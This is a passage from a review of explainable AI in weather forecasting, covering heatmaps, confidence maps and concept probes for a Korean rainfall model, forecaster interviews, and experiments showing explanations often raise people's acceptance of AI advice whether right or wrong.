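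To answer the forecasters' question about reliability, Kim and colleagues corrected the network's confidence, which was much too high at long range. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy was 3 percentage points at one hour and 32 at six. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number before converting them to probabilities. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three rain classes give the top class a probability of 67 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 51 per cent, but the top class stays the same, so the forecast map doesn't change. Kim and colleagues trained another network to choose the divisor for each pixel. The gap at six hours fell to 0.3 points, though at four hours it fell only from 23 to 17. The correction doesn't explain why the network made a particular forecast.

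### The heatmap and the edge of the radar

Kim and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the seeds of new storms. To choose a heatmap method, they deleted the parts of the input that each method ranked highest. The forecasts worsened fastest when they deleted the parts ranked highest using integrated gradients. Like other deletion tests, this one ranks the methods but doesn't show how accurate any heatmap is.

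The researchers chose cases of extreme rainfall so that they could match the heatmaps to recognisable physical processes, and outside experts then examined the maps. For one cyclone, the heatmap highlighted an area along the Taebaek Mountains, where moist winds from two seas converge and rise. The match is plausible, but the network receives no wind data, so it can't have detected the converging winds directly. It may have learned that rain often develops there, or just responded to rain already on the radar.

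In a monsoon case, the heatmap highlighted the edge of the radar's coverage. Kim and colleagues call this an artefact and think the most likely cause was a storm system moving in from outside the radar's range. The heatmap could still be faithful, since the rain just inside the edge was the network's only evidence of what was coming. A forecaster who understood this would learn that the forecast depended on a storm the radar had only partly detected, but others might look for something important in the weather at the edge.

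The heatmaps were more informative when Kim and colleagues averaged them over 75 cases. The network mostly used radar data from within about 150 km of the forecast location, with more from the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. Rain moving at 60 km/h covers 150 km in two and a half hours, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the network's forecasts for three hours and beyond may be guesses. Forecasters could learn this in training and use it on every shift without looking at a heatmap.

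### Four forecasters rate three prototypes

Four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration compared three versions of the display. Prototype A showed only the model's predictions. Prototype B added the scores by rainfall type, the heatmap and the confidence map. Prototype C simplified the heatmap module and added weather maps that the model doesn't use, because forecasters had asked for other data to check the explanations against. The forecasters rated on a five-point scale whether they could understand each explanation, would use it in practice and could trust the prediction.

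They trusted the predictions more in B and C than in A. The individual modules did less well:

| What forecasters had asked | Module | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Are there consistent errors in some kinds of rain? | Past scores for the current rainfall type | raised trust somewhat |
| Where are the seeds of new storms? | Heatmap | hard to understand, unlikely to be used |
| How reliable is the forecast here? | Confidence map | raised trust somewhat, unlikely to be used |

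The forecasters said that the heatmap and the confidence map took too much effort when they often have to decide quickly. The only module they didn't criticize for this reports the model's track record in similar weather. They also wanted the display linked to the systems they already use. The researchers built the confidence map to answer a question from the meetings, but the forecasters still didn't expect to use it, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on stated needs.

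Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps were hard to read partly because the network takes in only radar data. Its heatmaps can highlight the movement of existing rain but not the humidity or winds that produce it. This probably made the forecasters' question about new storms impossible to answer, since a storm that hasn't yet produced rain barely shows up on radar.

The abstract reports that the explanations increased "decision utility", but the study didn't score any forecasts or decisions. The question about usefulness asked only whether forecasters would use the module. The study also had only four forecasters. Even a unanimous preference for B over A would happen by chance one time in 16 if each forecaster were equally likely to prefer either. The higher trust in C is even harder to interpret because C added weather maps as well as changing the explanation, and forecasters might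 trust any display more if it lets them check the prediction against other data.

### Similar cases and named mechanisms

The same group's next system shows forecasters past storms and the names of rainfall mechanisms instead of heatmaps. In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a related rainfall network trained on Korean radar data from 2018 to 2021. For each area of rain, the system finds the three most similar past cases. It labels the current rain and each past case with the five most probable mechanisms, such as a stationary front or rain from easterly winds.

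The labels come from concept probes, simple models like those MacMillan and Ouellette used to match GraphCast's features to cyclones. Kim and colleagues collected 7,343 labelled samples, many of them from the reports Korean forecasters write after each day's weather. They kept the 63 mechanisms that had at least 20 samples and trained a probe for each.

Each probe multiplies the network's internal numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. Suppose the network has two internal numbers, 3 and 4, for an area of rain, and the probe for stationary fronts has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. The total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which converts to a probability of about 73 per cent. The real probes use 22,680 numbers for each area of rain. They are deliberately simple because a complicated probe might learn to recognise fronts by itself, even if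 the network did not represent them.

The probes had an average F1 score of 0.77 and an accuracy of 77 per cent. Two more complex kinds of probe had F1 scores of about 0.57. Kim and colleagues tested each probe on a sample of cases with and without its mechanism, and the mechanisms were probably more common in these samples than in daily weather. If a mechanism causes 2 per cent of rain areas and a probe is right 77 per cent of the time whether or not the mechanism is present, only about 6 per cent of the areas it flags will have that mechanism. The display shows only the five most probable labels, so it would make fewer of these errors, but its percentages could still be much too high for rare mechanisms.

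Kim and colleagues tested whether a mechanism affects the forecast by shifting the network's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associates with it. In a case of easterly rain in November 2020, a shift one way expanded the area of heavier rain in the south of the system, and a shift the other way shrank it. Over many cases, forecasts of rain above 30 mm an hour responded most to mechanisms that forecasters associate with heavy rain, such as typhoons and isolated thunderstorms. This is some evidence that the network uses information about the mechanisms, but the paper reports no comparison with shifts in random directions.

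To find similar cases, the system compares the network's internal numbers for the current weather with those for past weather. Two cases are close if the differences between their numbers are small:

distance² = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of internal number i in the two cases. The full comparison uses nearly 1.7 million numbers and takes 6.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues reduced this to 1.5 seconds by comparing only the 300 or so numbers that respond most distinctively to the mechanisms the probes find in the current rain.

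On average, about 1.4 of the three nearest cases on the screen (47 per cent) had the right mechanism according to the human labels, almost the same as with the full comparison. The next seven cases together added only about half a match. This may be because the closest match is often the same storm at a slightly different time. Kim and colleagues noticed this and required similar cases to be at least a month apart, but it isn't clear whether the scores were calculated with this rule.

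The labels can be wrong even when the probes give them a high probability. Melting snow reflects radar strongly and can look like intense rain, an effect called the bright band. The probes labelled bright-band examples as convection, the kind of rain that thunderstorms produce, with nearly 100 per cent probability, and the five versions of each probe almost completely agreed. Kim and colleagues present this as a clue for developers that the network may overestimate rain in these conditions. But a forecaster who didn't recognise the bright band would see a plausible mechanism with a high probability, which could make the forecast seem more reliable than it was.

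Forecasters and other experts helped to design the display, and user interviews determined how many cases and labels it shows. According to the paper, the display is ready to deploy on the weather service's internal website. The paper reports no ratings of the finished display and no test of whether it changes forecasts. The listed functions don't include showing the model's forecast for each past case or what happened afterwards, so a forecaster can see that today's rain resembles a past storm but not whether the model predicted that storm correctly.

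### Verification and personal experience

American forecasters weigh explanations against other ways of learning about a model. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each about one of two experimental products, either a random forest that predicts severe hail or an image network that predicts what form storms will take.

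Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 pieces of information about guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, first for training and then for live operations. At least half called seven of them essential in both settings, including how the guidance performs against observations, when it fails, what its input variables are, and the input values behind a particular output. Another item was which information the model treats as most important, shown for example in input rankings or heatmaps. Cains and colleagues don't list it among the items that at least half the forecasters called essential. Forecasters wanted to know why guidance works or fails, but mainly while getting to know it.

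In interviews, one forecaster said they didn't need to know how a model derived its output if it performed well. Another didn't trust black boxes without understanding them and seeing them in action, but said a model's workings mattered less once they trusted it. A third wanted forecasters' training before the storm season to explain how the probabilities are derived, and didn't want that explanation on the day of a severe event.

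Some forecasters described uses for an explanation of a single forecast. One saw the product predict a rotating storm in an unexpected place and wanted to check whether a simulated track of rotation in the inputs was responsible. Another said that knowing which variables the model had already combined would make it unnecessary to check them all again. That would save time and could also keep forecasters from counting the same evidence twice, once in the guidance and once in their own charts.

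Forecasters seem to mean something different by "explainable" than researchers do. *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, reports preliminary results from interviews with more than 25 forecasters. Researchers who write about these terms concentrate on a model's performance and technical workings, while the forecasters talked more about their own experience with a product, its display, and how it would fit into their conversations with colleagues, emergency managers and broadcasters. For a forecaster, an explainable product may be one whose output she can justify to an emergency manager. A SHAP chart might not help her do that, even if it accurately reflects how the model works.

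*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) drew on 29 interviews and found that some forecasters cared little about how a product was developed and more about how well it verified and helped them do their jobs. The 29 include the same 16 interviews about severe weather, and the conference abstract probably draws on many of the same people, so this isn't independent confirmation. Participants in a 2021 testbed survey, *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, also judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance.

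*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 forecasters in three cities in 2024 and 2025. In two of the cities, the researchers asked forecasters what it would take for them to trust learned models as much as conventional ones. The forecasters wanted comparisons with observations and conventional models, case studies of extreme weather, and 6 to 12 months of using both kinds of model side by side. They also wanted to know what data the developers had used for training and whether the forecasts were physically consistent.

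The forecasters asked for several ways to look up a model's record by place, season or weather situation. They did not ask for heatmaps or rankings of predictors. One forecaster wanted to see how models had performed in similar past cases. The Korean system can already find similar cases, so adding the model's past errors to its display would come close to meeting this request. The matches would still need to be good, because the model's record on three past storms isn't very informative if only one or two of them had the same mechanism.

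### What ratings and interviews can measure

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow (2025)* divides what user studies measure into task performance, trust calibration (knowing when to trust a model and when not to), and self-reported understanding and trust. It cites a survey that found such measures often disagree. The Korean ratings and the American interviews are mostly self-reports.

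Poor ratings are more informative than good ones, because a heatmap that forecasters can't understand and don't expect to open is unlikely to help them during a storm, however faithful it is. But the Korean forecasters had never used the prototype on shift, and some might have found the heatmap easier to read after a season of practice.

Good ratings are hard to interpret because forecasters may trust a product more without being better at judging when it is wrong. In the interviews by Cains and colleagues, 14 of the 16 forecasters said that the verification results increased the product's trustworthiness, and 13 said the same of information about the modelling technique. Hardly any of the information lowered it. The researchers didn't show anyone the same kind of information about a poor product, so the higher ratings may have been justified, or they may partly reflect the reassurance of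 having more information. A study could test this by giving some forecasters the slides for a product with a hidden fault and checking whether they rated it lower.

Interviews are better than rating scales at showing why forecasters ignore an explanation and what they might do with it. Cains and colleagues asked forecasters to think aloud as they read, and found uses that a five-point scale would have missed, such as checking an unexpected storm against the model's inputs. One forecaster raised a rating for the hail product from 2 to 8 out of 10 after reading about it, but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further, because machine learning can produce spurious results.

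### Displays in routine use

ProbSevere's pop-up of storm probabilities and predictor values is the clearest example of an explanation-like display in routine use. The current version became operational at NOAA in August 2025, according to CIMSS's *ProbSevere v3*. CIMSS's *The impact of satellite inputs in ProbSevere v3* describes another display, a graph of how a storm's probabilities have changed over time, which opens when the user double-clicks the storm.

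The pop-up shows the model's input values but not how each one affected the output. For instance, it might show strong wind shear and little lightning without showing that the lack of lightning lowered the hail probability by 15 percentage points. Forecasters can still compare the inputs with radar and notice a bad one, and many of the American forecasters considered it essential to see the inputs behind an output. The graph shows jumps in the guidance, which forecasters already look for.

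In ProbSevere's quick guide, CIMSS also warns forecasters that shallow storms and storms with little lightning often get low probabilities, and that poor tracking of storms within a squall line can distort the trend. These warnings describe the model's behaviour over many cases, so they are a kind of global explanation, although writing them requires no attribution method. A forecaster watching a shallow storm with a low tornado probability can use the warning immediately.

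No public documentation appears to describe a display in routine use that shows how much each predictor contributed to a storm's probability. Computing power probably isn't the obstacle for ProbSevere, because its models are made of decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are quick to calculate. Developers would still have to choose how to divide credit among correlated predictors and find room for the results on a crowded screen.

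### Explanations in words

National Weather Service forecasters already explain their forecasts in regular published discussions, which cover the weather systems behind a forecast and its uncertainties. Language models could draft similar text from forecast maps. *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports a test of this by Timothy Higgins, Antonios Mamalakis and Chirag Agarwal at the University of Virginia. Their dataset, SynopticBench, has more than 1.3 million examples that pair forecast data with Weather Service discussions.

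The team also created a measure called SPACE, which checks whether the text names the right weather features and puts them in the right places. Standard measures of text similarity can miss serious errors because a wrong discussion may share most of its words with a right one. In one example, a model described a trough of low pressure over the south-eastern United States when the forecast showed a ridge of high pressure. This text didn't score clearly worse on the standard measures, but its description of the pressure system scored zero on SPACE.

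None of the models consistently beat a simple method based on the usual climate across the whole forecast area. They were better at telling high pressure from low than at locating either one. The error in the trough example could easily mislead a reader, because fluent text about a trough sounds as professional as text about a ridge.

A perfect score on this test would show only that the text describes the forecast map correctly. A discussion can describe a ridge keeping the Southeast dry without explaining why a learned model predicted the ridge. Explaining the model would require a separate attribution or experiments with its inputs, and the explanation would be faithful only if that evidence was faithful too.

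## Controlled experiments on explanations outside weather

The 2022 testbed had no group that saw the guidance without its explanation. This comparison is common in other fields. Researchers have tested online workers judging product reviews and doctors reading medical scans, giving them the same advice with and without an explanation and scoring their decisions.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) describe its goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These don't always go together, since someone can trust a system more and manage it worse.

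### Acceptance and selective reliance

Suppose hail guidance is right in 80 of 100 cases. A forecaster working alone is right in 75 per cent of those 80 cases and in 60 per cent of the 20 where the guidance is wrong, so she gets 60 + 12 = 72 right. When she has the guidance but doesn't follow it, she uses her own judgement, which may also be wrong. The number she gets right is

80 × [a + (1 − a) × 0.75] + 20 × (1 − b) × 0.6

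where a is how often she follows the guidance when it is right and b is how often she follows it when it is wrong.

| How often she follows the guidance | Correct where the guidance is right (80 cases) | Correct where it is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 70% throughout | 74 | 3.6 | 77.6 |
| 90% throughout | 78 | 1.2 | 79.2 |
| Always | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 90% when it is right, 50% when it is wrong | 78 | 6 | 84 |

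An explanation that raises her acceptance from 70 to 90 per cent improves her total from 77.6 to 79.2, which a researcher who measured only average accuracy would count as a success. But she now corrects 1.2 of the guidance's 20 errors instead of 3.6, so she is a weaker check on it. She gets 4 more cases right when the guidance is right and 2.4 fewer when it is wrong. The explanation does more harm than good if her errors when the guidance is wrong are more than about 1.7 times as harmful as her errors when it is right, which they could be if the guidance tends to fail on unusual and dangerous storms.

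Selective reliance gives 84, better than either the forecaster or the guidance alone. The forecaster can benefit even if she isn't very good at recognising bad guidance. Following the guidance in 90 per cent of the cases where it is right and 80 per cent of the cases where it is wrong gives 80.4, slightly better than always following it. Researchers need to measure a and b separately to find out whether an explanation has this effect.

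### Highlighted words and written arguments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each earlier study where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than the people who used it. For example, in a study on judging nutrition, people alone were right 46 per cent of the time, the AI 75 per cent, and people with the AI 74 per cent. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to copy it will raise their accuracy.

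Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument the researchers had prepared. After every case, participants learned whether they were right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus only if they beat the AI's accuracy.

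On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, the figure was 88 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For the reviews, phrases that one of the researchers picked out by hand did no better than the automatic highlights.

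On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that the averages don't show. So the explanations made people accept the AI's answers more often, whether or not they were right. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

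The study also tested an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, the display gave the case only for its answer, and when it was unsure, the display also gave the case for the second most likely answer. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and people's final accuracy was no better than with the confidence score alone.

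This experiment compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, so it closely matches hazard guidance, which already gives a probability.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found conditions in which explanations made people more selective and so reduced overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and that earlier explanations often took about as much effort to check as doing the task unaided.

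They tested this in five studies with 731 paid online participants. In the main task, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only its suggested exit. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route didn't clearly reduce overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, where solving the maze unaided takes far more effort than following a coloured line, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. When the explanation was written directions such as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong answers about as much as with no explanation.

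Two other changes reduced overreliance. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents made people accept fewer wrong answers. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. The group was small, but the result shows that overreliance can disappear when an error is obvious.

However, the highlighted route is an unusually strong explanation, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. A heatmap or SHAP chart describes only what the model did with its inputs, and can be completely faithful to the model even when the forecast is wrong. The closest weather equivalent to the route is the SHAP chart that exposed a road temperature of 29 °C in icy weather, because a forecaster can check that number against an observation in seconds.

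The simulated explanations also always showed where the AI had gone wrong, which real explanation methods can't guarantee.

### Why explanations raise acceptance

One possible reason is that people take an explanation, whatever its content, as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people's explanations led listeners to agree even when the explanations were wrong. This doesn't always happen. In the maze experiments, written directions didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed cues that might affect trust. For example, they called the AI's answers suggestions and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

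Another reason is the effort of checking. If an explanation is hard to check, accepting the answer is still the easiest option. An explanation can save a lot of effort on a hard task, but only if checking it is much easier than doing the task, and it can save little on an easy one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier research that forced people to think, for example by making them wait before seeing an explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also followed the AI less often when it was right, so the gain in overall accuracy was not significant. The participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason to be careful with ratings like those the Korean forecasters gave.

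*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a paper from one of the research teams in the DARPA programme, lists the need to tailor explanations closely to their scenario among the team's main lessons. Highlighting a route works for a maze because it fits the question the person is trying to answer, but there may be no equivalent for a hail probability.

### Averages over many experiments

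Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. To compare tasks with different scores, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread among participants:

g ≈ (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

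On average, people using an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would be a loss of nearly 2 points.

Neither the AI's explanations nor its displayed confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on both. Their evidence doesn't rule out that particular explanations help, because it compares experiments with different tasks and participants. They also had too few studies to test whether explanations work better with some kinds of AI. Several experiments like Bansal's would also average near zero, because gains when the AI is right would cancel losses when it is wrong.

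The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In a group of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people alone were right about fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

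This would favour experienced forecasters only where they are more skilful than the guidance. The 2022 testbed can't show whether they were, because nobody scored the guidance alone.

In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and combine their results. People using the AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

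That improvement needn't come from better judgement. In the hail example, the forecaster alone gets 72 cases right. If she accepts the guidance 90 per cent of the time instead of 70, her gain over those 72 rises from 5.6 to 7.2 cases, even though she catches fewer of the guidance's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues report no corresponding result for explanations when the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI. They call their analysis of explanations exploratory, and they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. An explanation from a generative model may also contain information the person needs to do the task, which a SHAP chart of a hail forecast usually doesn't.

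### Doctors reading images

Doctors who read scans are a better comparison for forecasters than online workers, because they are trained to find small signs of danger in images and are responsible for the result. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They rated only eight as low risk of bias, and about two-thirds of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians.

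Clinicians mostly liked the explanations. A benefit was reported by 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding directly and by 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, and two found that they did. Both used displays designed to make clinicians think again, such as one that gave arguments for and against a diagnosis.

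Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Jin and colleagues that separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5, 87.7 and 88.5 per cent, respectively. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the further 0.8 points from the heatmap were not significant. If every surgeon read every scan, those 0.8 points amount to about seven more correct answers out of 875. Of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing the heatmap, 31 per cent were to a wrong answer.

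Rezaeian and colleagues had 28 clinicians assess breast cancer images with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the display harder to understand and lowered the clinicians' accuracy compared with the simplest version. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues studied 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical descriptions reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result.

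Showing people similar past cases has had more encouraging results. Cabitza and colleagues found that it raised clinicians' accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, though only 16 clinicians took part. Ud Din and colleagues think such displays help because the reader has to compare cases instead of just looking at a highlighted area. This gives some support to the Korean display of similar storms, which nobody has yet tested with scored forecasts.

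### Dermatologists and an explanation in their own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provides the most positive evidence from a larger group of specialists. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with an AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later with both its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma and outlined where they appeared. The developers had trained the model on explanations that dermatologists had marked on images.

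Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant improvement but equal to less than half an extra image classified correctly per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Chanda and colleagues' previous study had found a smaller, non-significant benefit. They suggest this was because the earlier version showed too many explanations, including low-confidence ones, whereas the new version showed only the one with the highest confidence.

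The counts also hint at selective reliance. The 25 dermatologists who took part on site made 400 diagnoses in each phase. They agreed with the AI 342 times without explanations and 355 times with them, and made about nine more correct diagnoses with explanations. There were only two possible diagnoses, so each new agreement either corrected a mistake or created one. If the AI gave the same diagnoses in both phases, the net 13 extra agreements would be about 11 corrections and two new mistakes. If the AI was as accurate on these images as on its main test set, 13 extra agreements at random would have given about eight corrections and five mistakes. However, this evidence depends on only 13 diagnoses, and the improvement in this group wasn't statistically significant.

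The order of the two phases is a more serious weakness. The explanations always came second, on the same images in the same sequence, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from having seen the images before. Even if doctors remember medical images poorly, as Chanda and colleagues argue, practice could still have had an effect. Showing explanations first to a random half of the dermatologists could have separated the effect of the explanations from those of practice and memory.

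Studies of explanations often don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second look. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They had already read the same scans once without the heatmaps, so a second look alone might have raised their accuracy.

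### How far the results apply to forecasters

Forecasters get feedback on many of their decisions within hours, which might teach them when to doubt the guidance. In Bansal's experiment, participants got feedback after every case, yet explanations still led them to accept wrong answers on two of the three tasks. They also saw eight AI errors in about 13 minutes, while a forecaster might wait a season to see as many in tornado guidance. Forecasters' feedback is also less complete, because hail that falls on farmland at night often goes unreported.

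Forecasters also have more information than the participants in these experiments. Dermatologists in Chanda's study had only the image, without the patient's history, and online workers had only the review. A forecaster can compare the guidance with several other sources, so she may recognise its errors without an explanation and gain less from having one. In the testbed, participants with the guidance reported looking at more products, so an explanation may not replace a forecaster's other checks.

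Deadlines probably make forecasters more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it is right. Checking an explanation takes time, and during severe weather that time is taken from other storms. The laboratory participants dealt with one case at a time, and Chanda's dermatologists could pause. There is little evidence from live work. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Carlile and colleagues in which 45 emergency physicians received an AI's reading of chest X-rays with a Grad-CAM heatmap during normal shifts and did not change their diagnoses. Busy doctors may ignore an AI display, in which case the explanation would neither help nor mislead them. Another live study, of narrowed neck arteries, reported better diagnoses at three hospitals, so the result probably depends on the task and the display.

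Forecasters also make a different kind of decision from participants in most of these experiments, who either accepted or rejected an answer. A forecaster who expects a 20 per cent chance of hail and sees guidance of 60 per cent can settle on 35. An explanation might move her only part of the way towards the guidance, which would limit both the benefit when the guidance is good and the damage when it is bad. Severe weather is also much rarer than melanoma was in Chanda's images, so accuracy over all cases would mostly reflect ordinary weather rather than the severe events that matter most.

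The increase in acceptance is the finding most likely to carry over to forecasters, because it appeared in different tasks and, in some studies, with trained clinicians, but its size among forecasters is unknown. The maze result is the best reason to expect that some explanations could help them, particularly displays that let them check the guidance quickly. If the guidance gives a high tornado probability because the ensemble forecasts strong rotation in one part of a storm, the display could mark that place on the radar. The forecaster could see in a few seconds whether the real storm is rotating there, which she couldn't learn from a ranked list of predictors.
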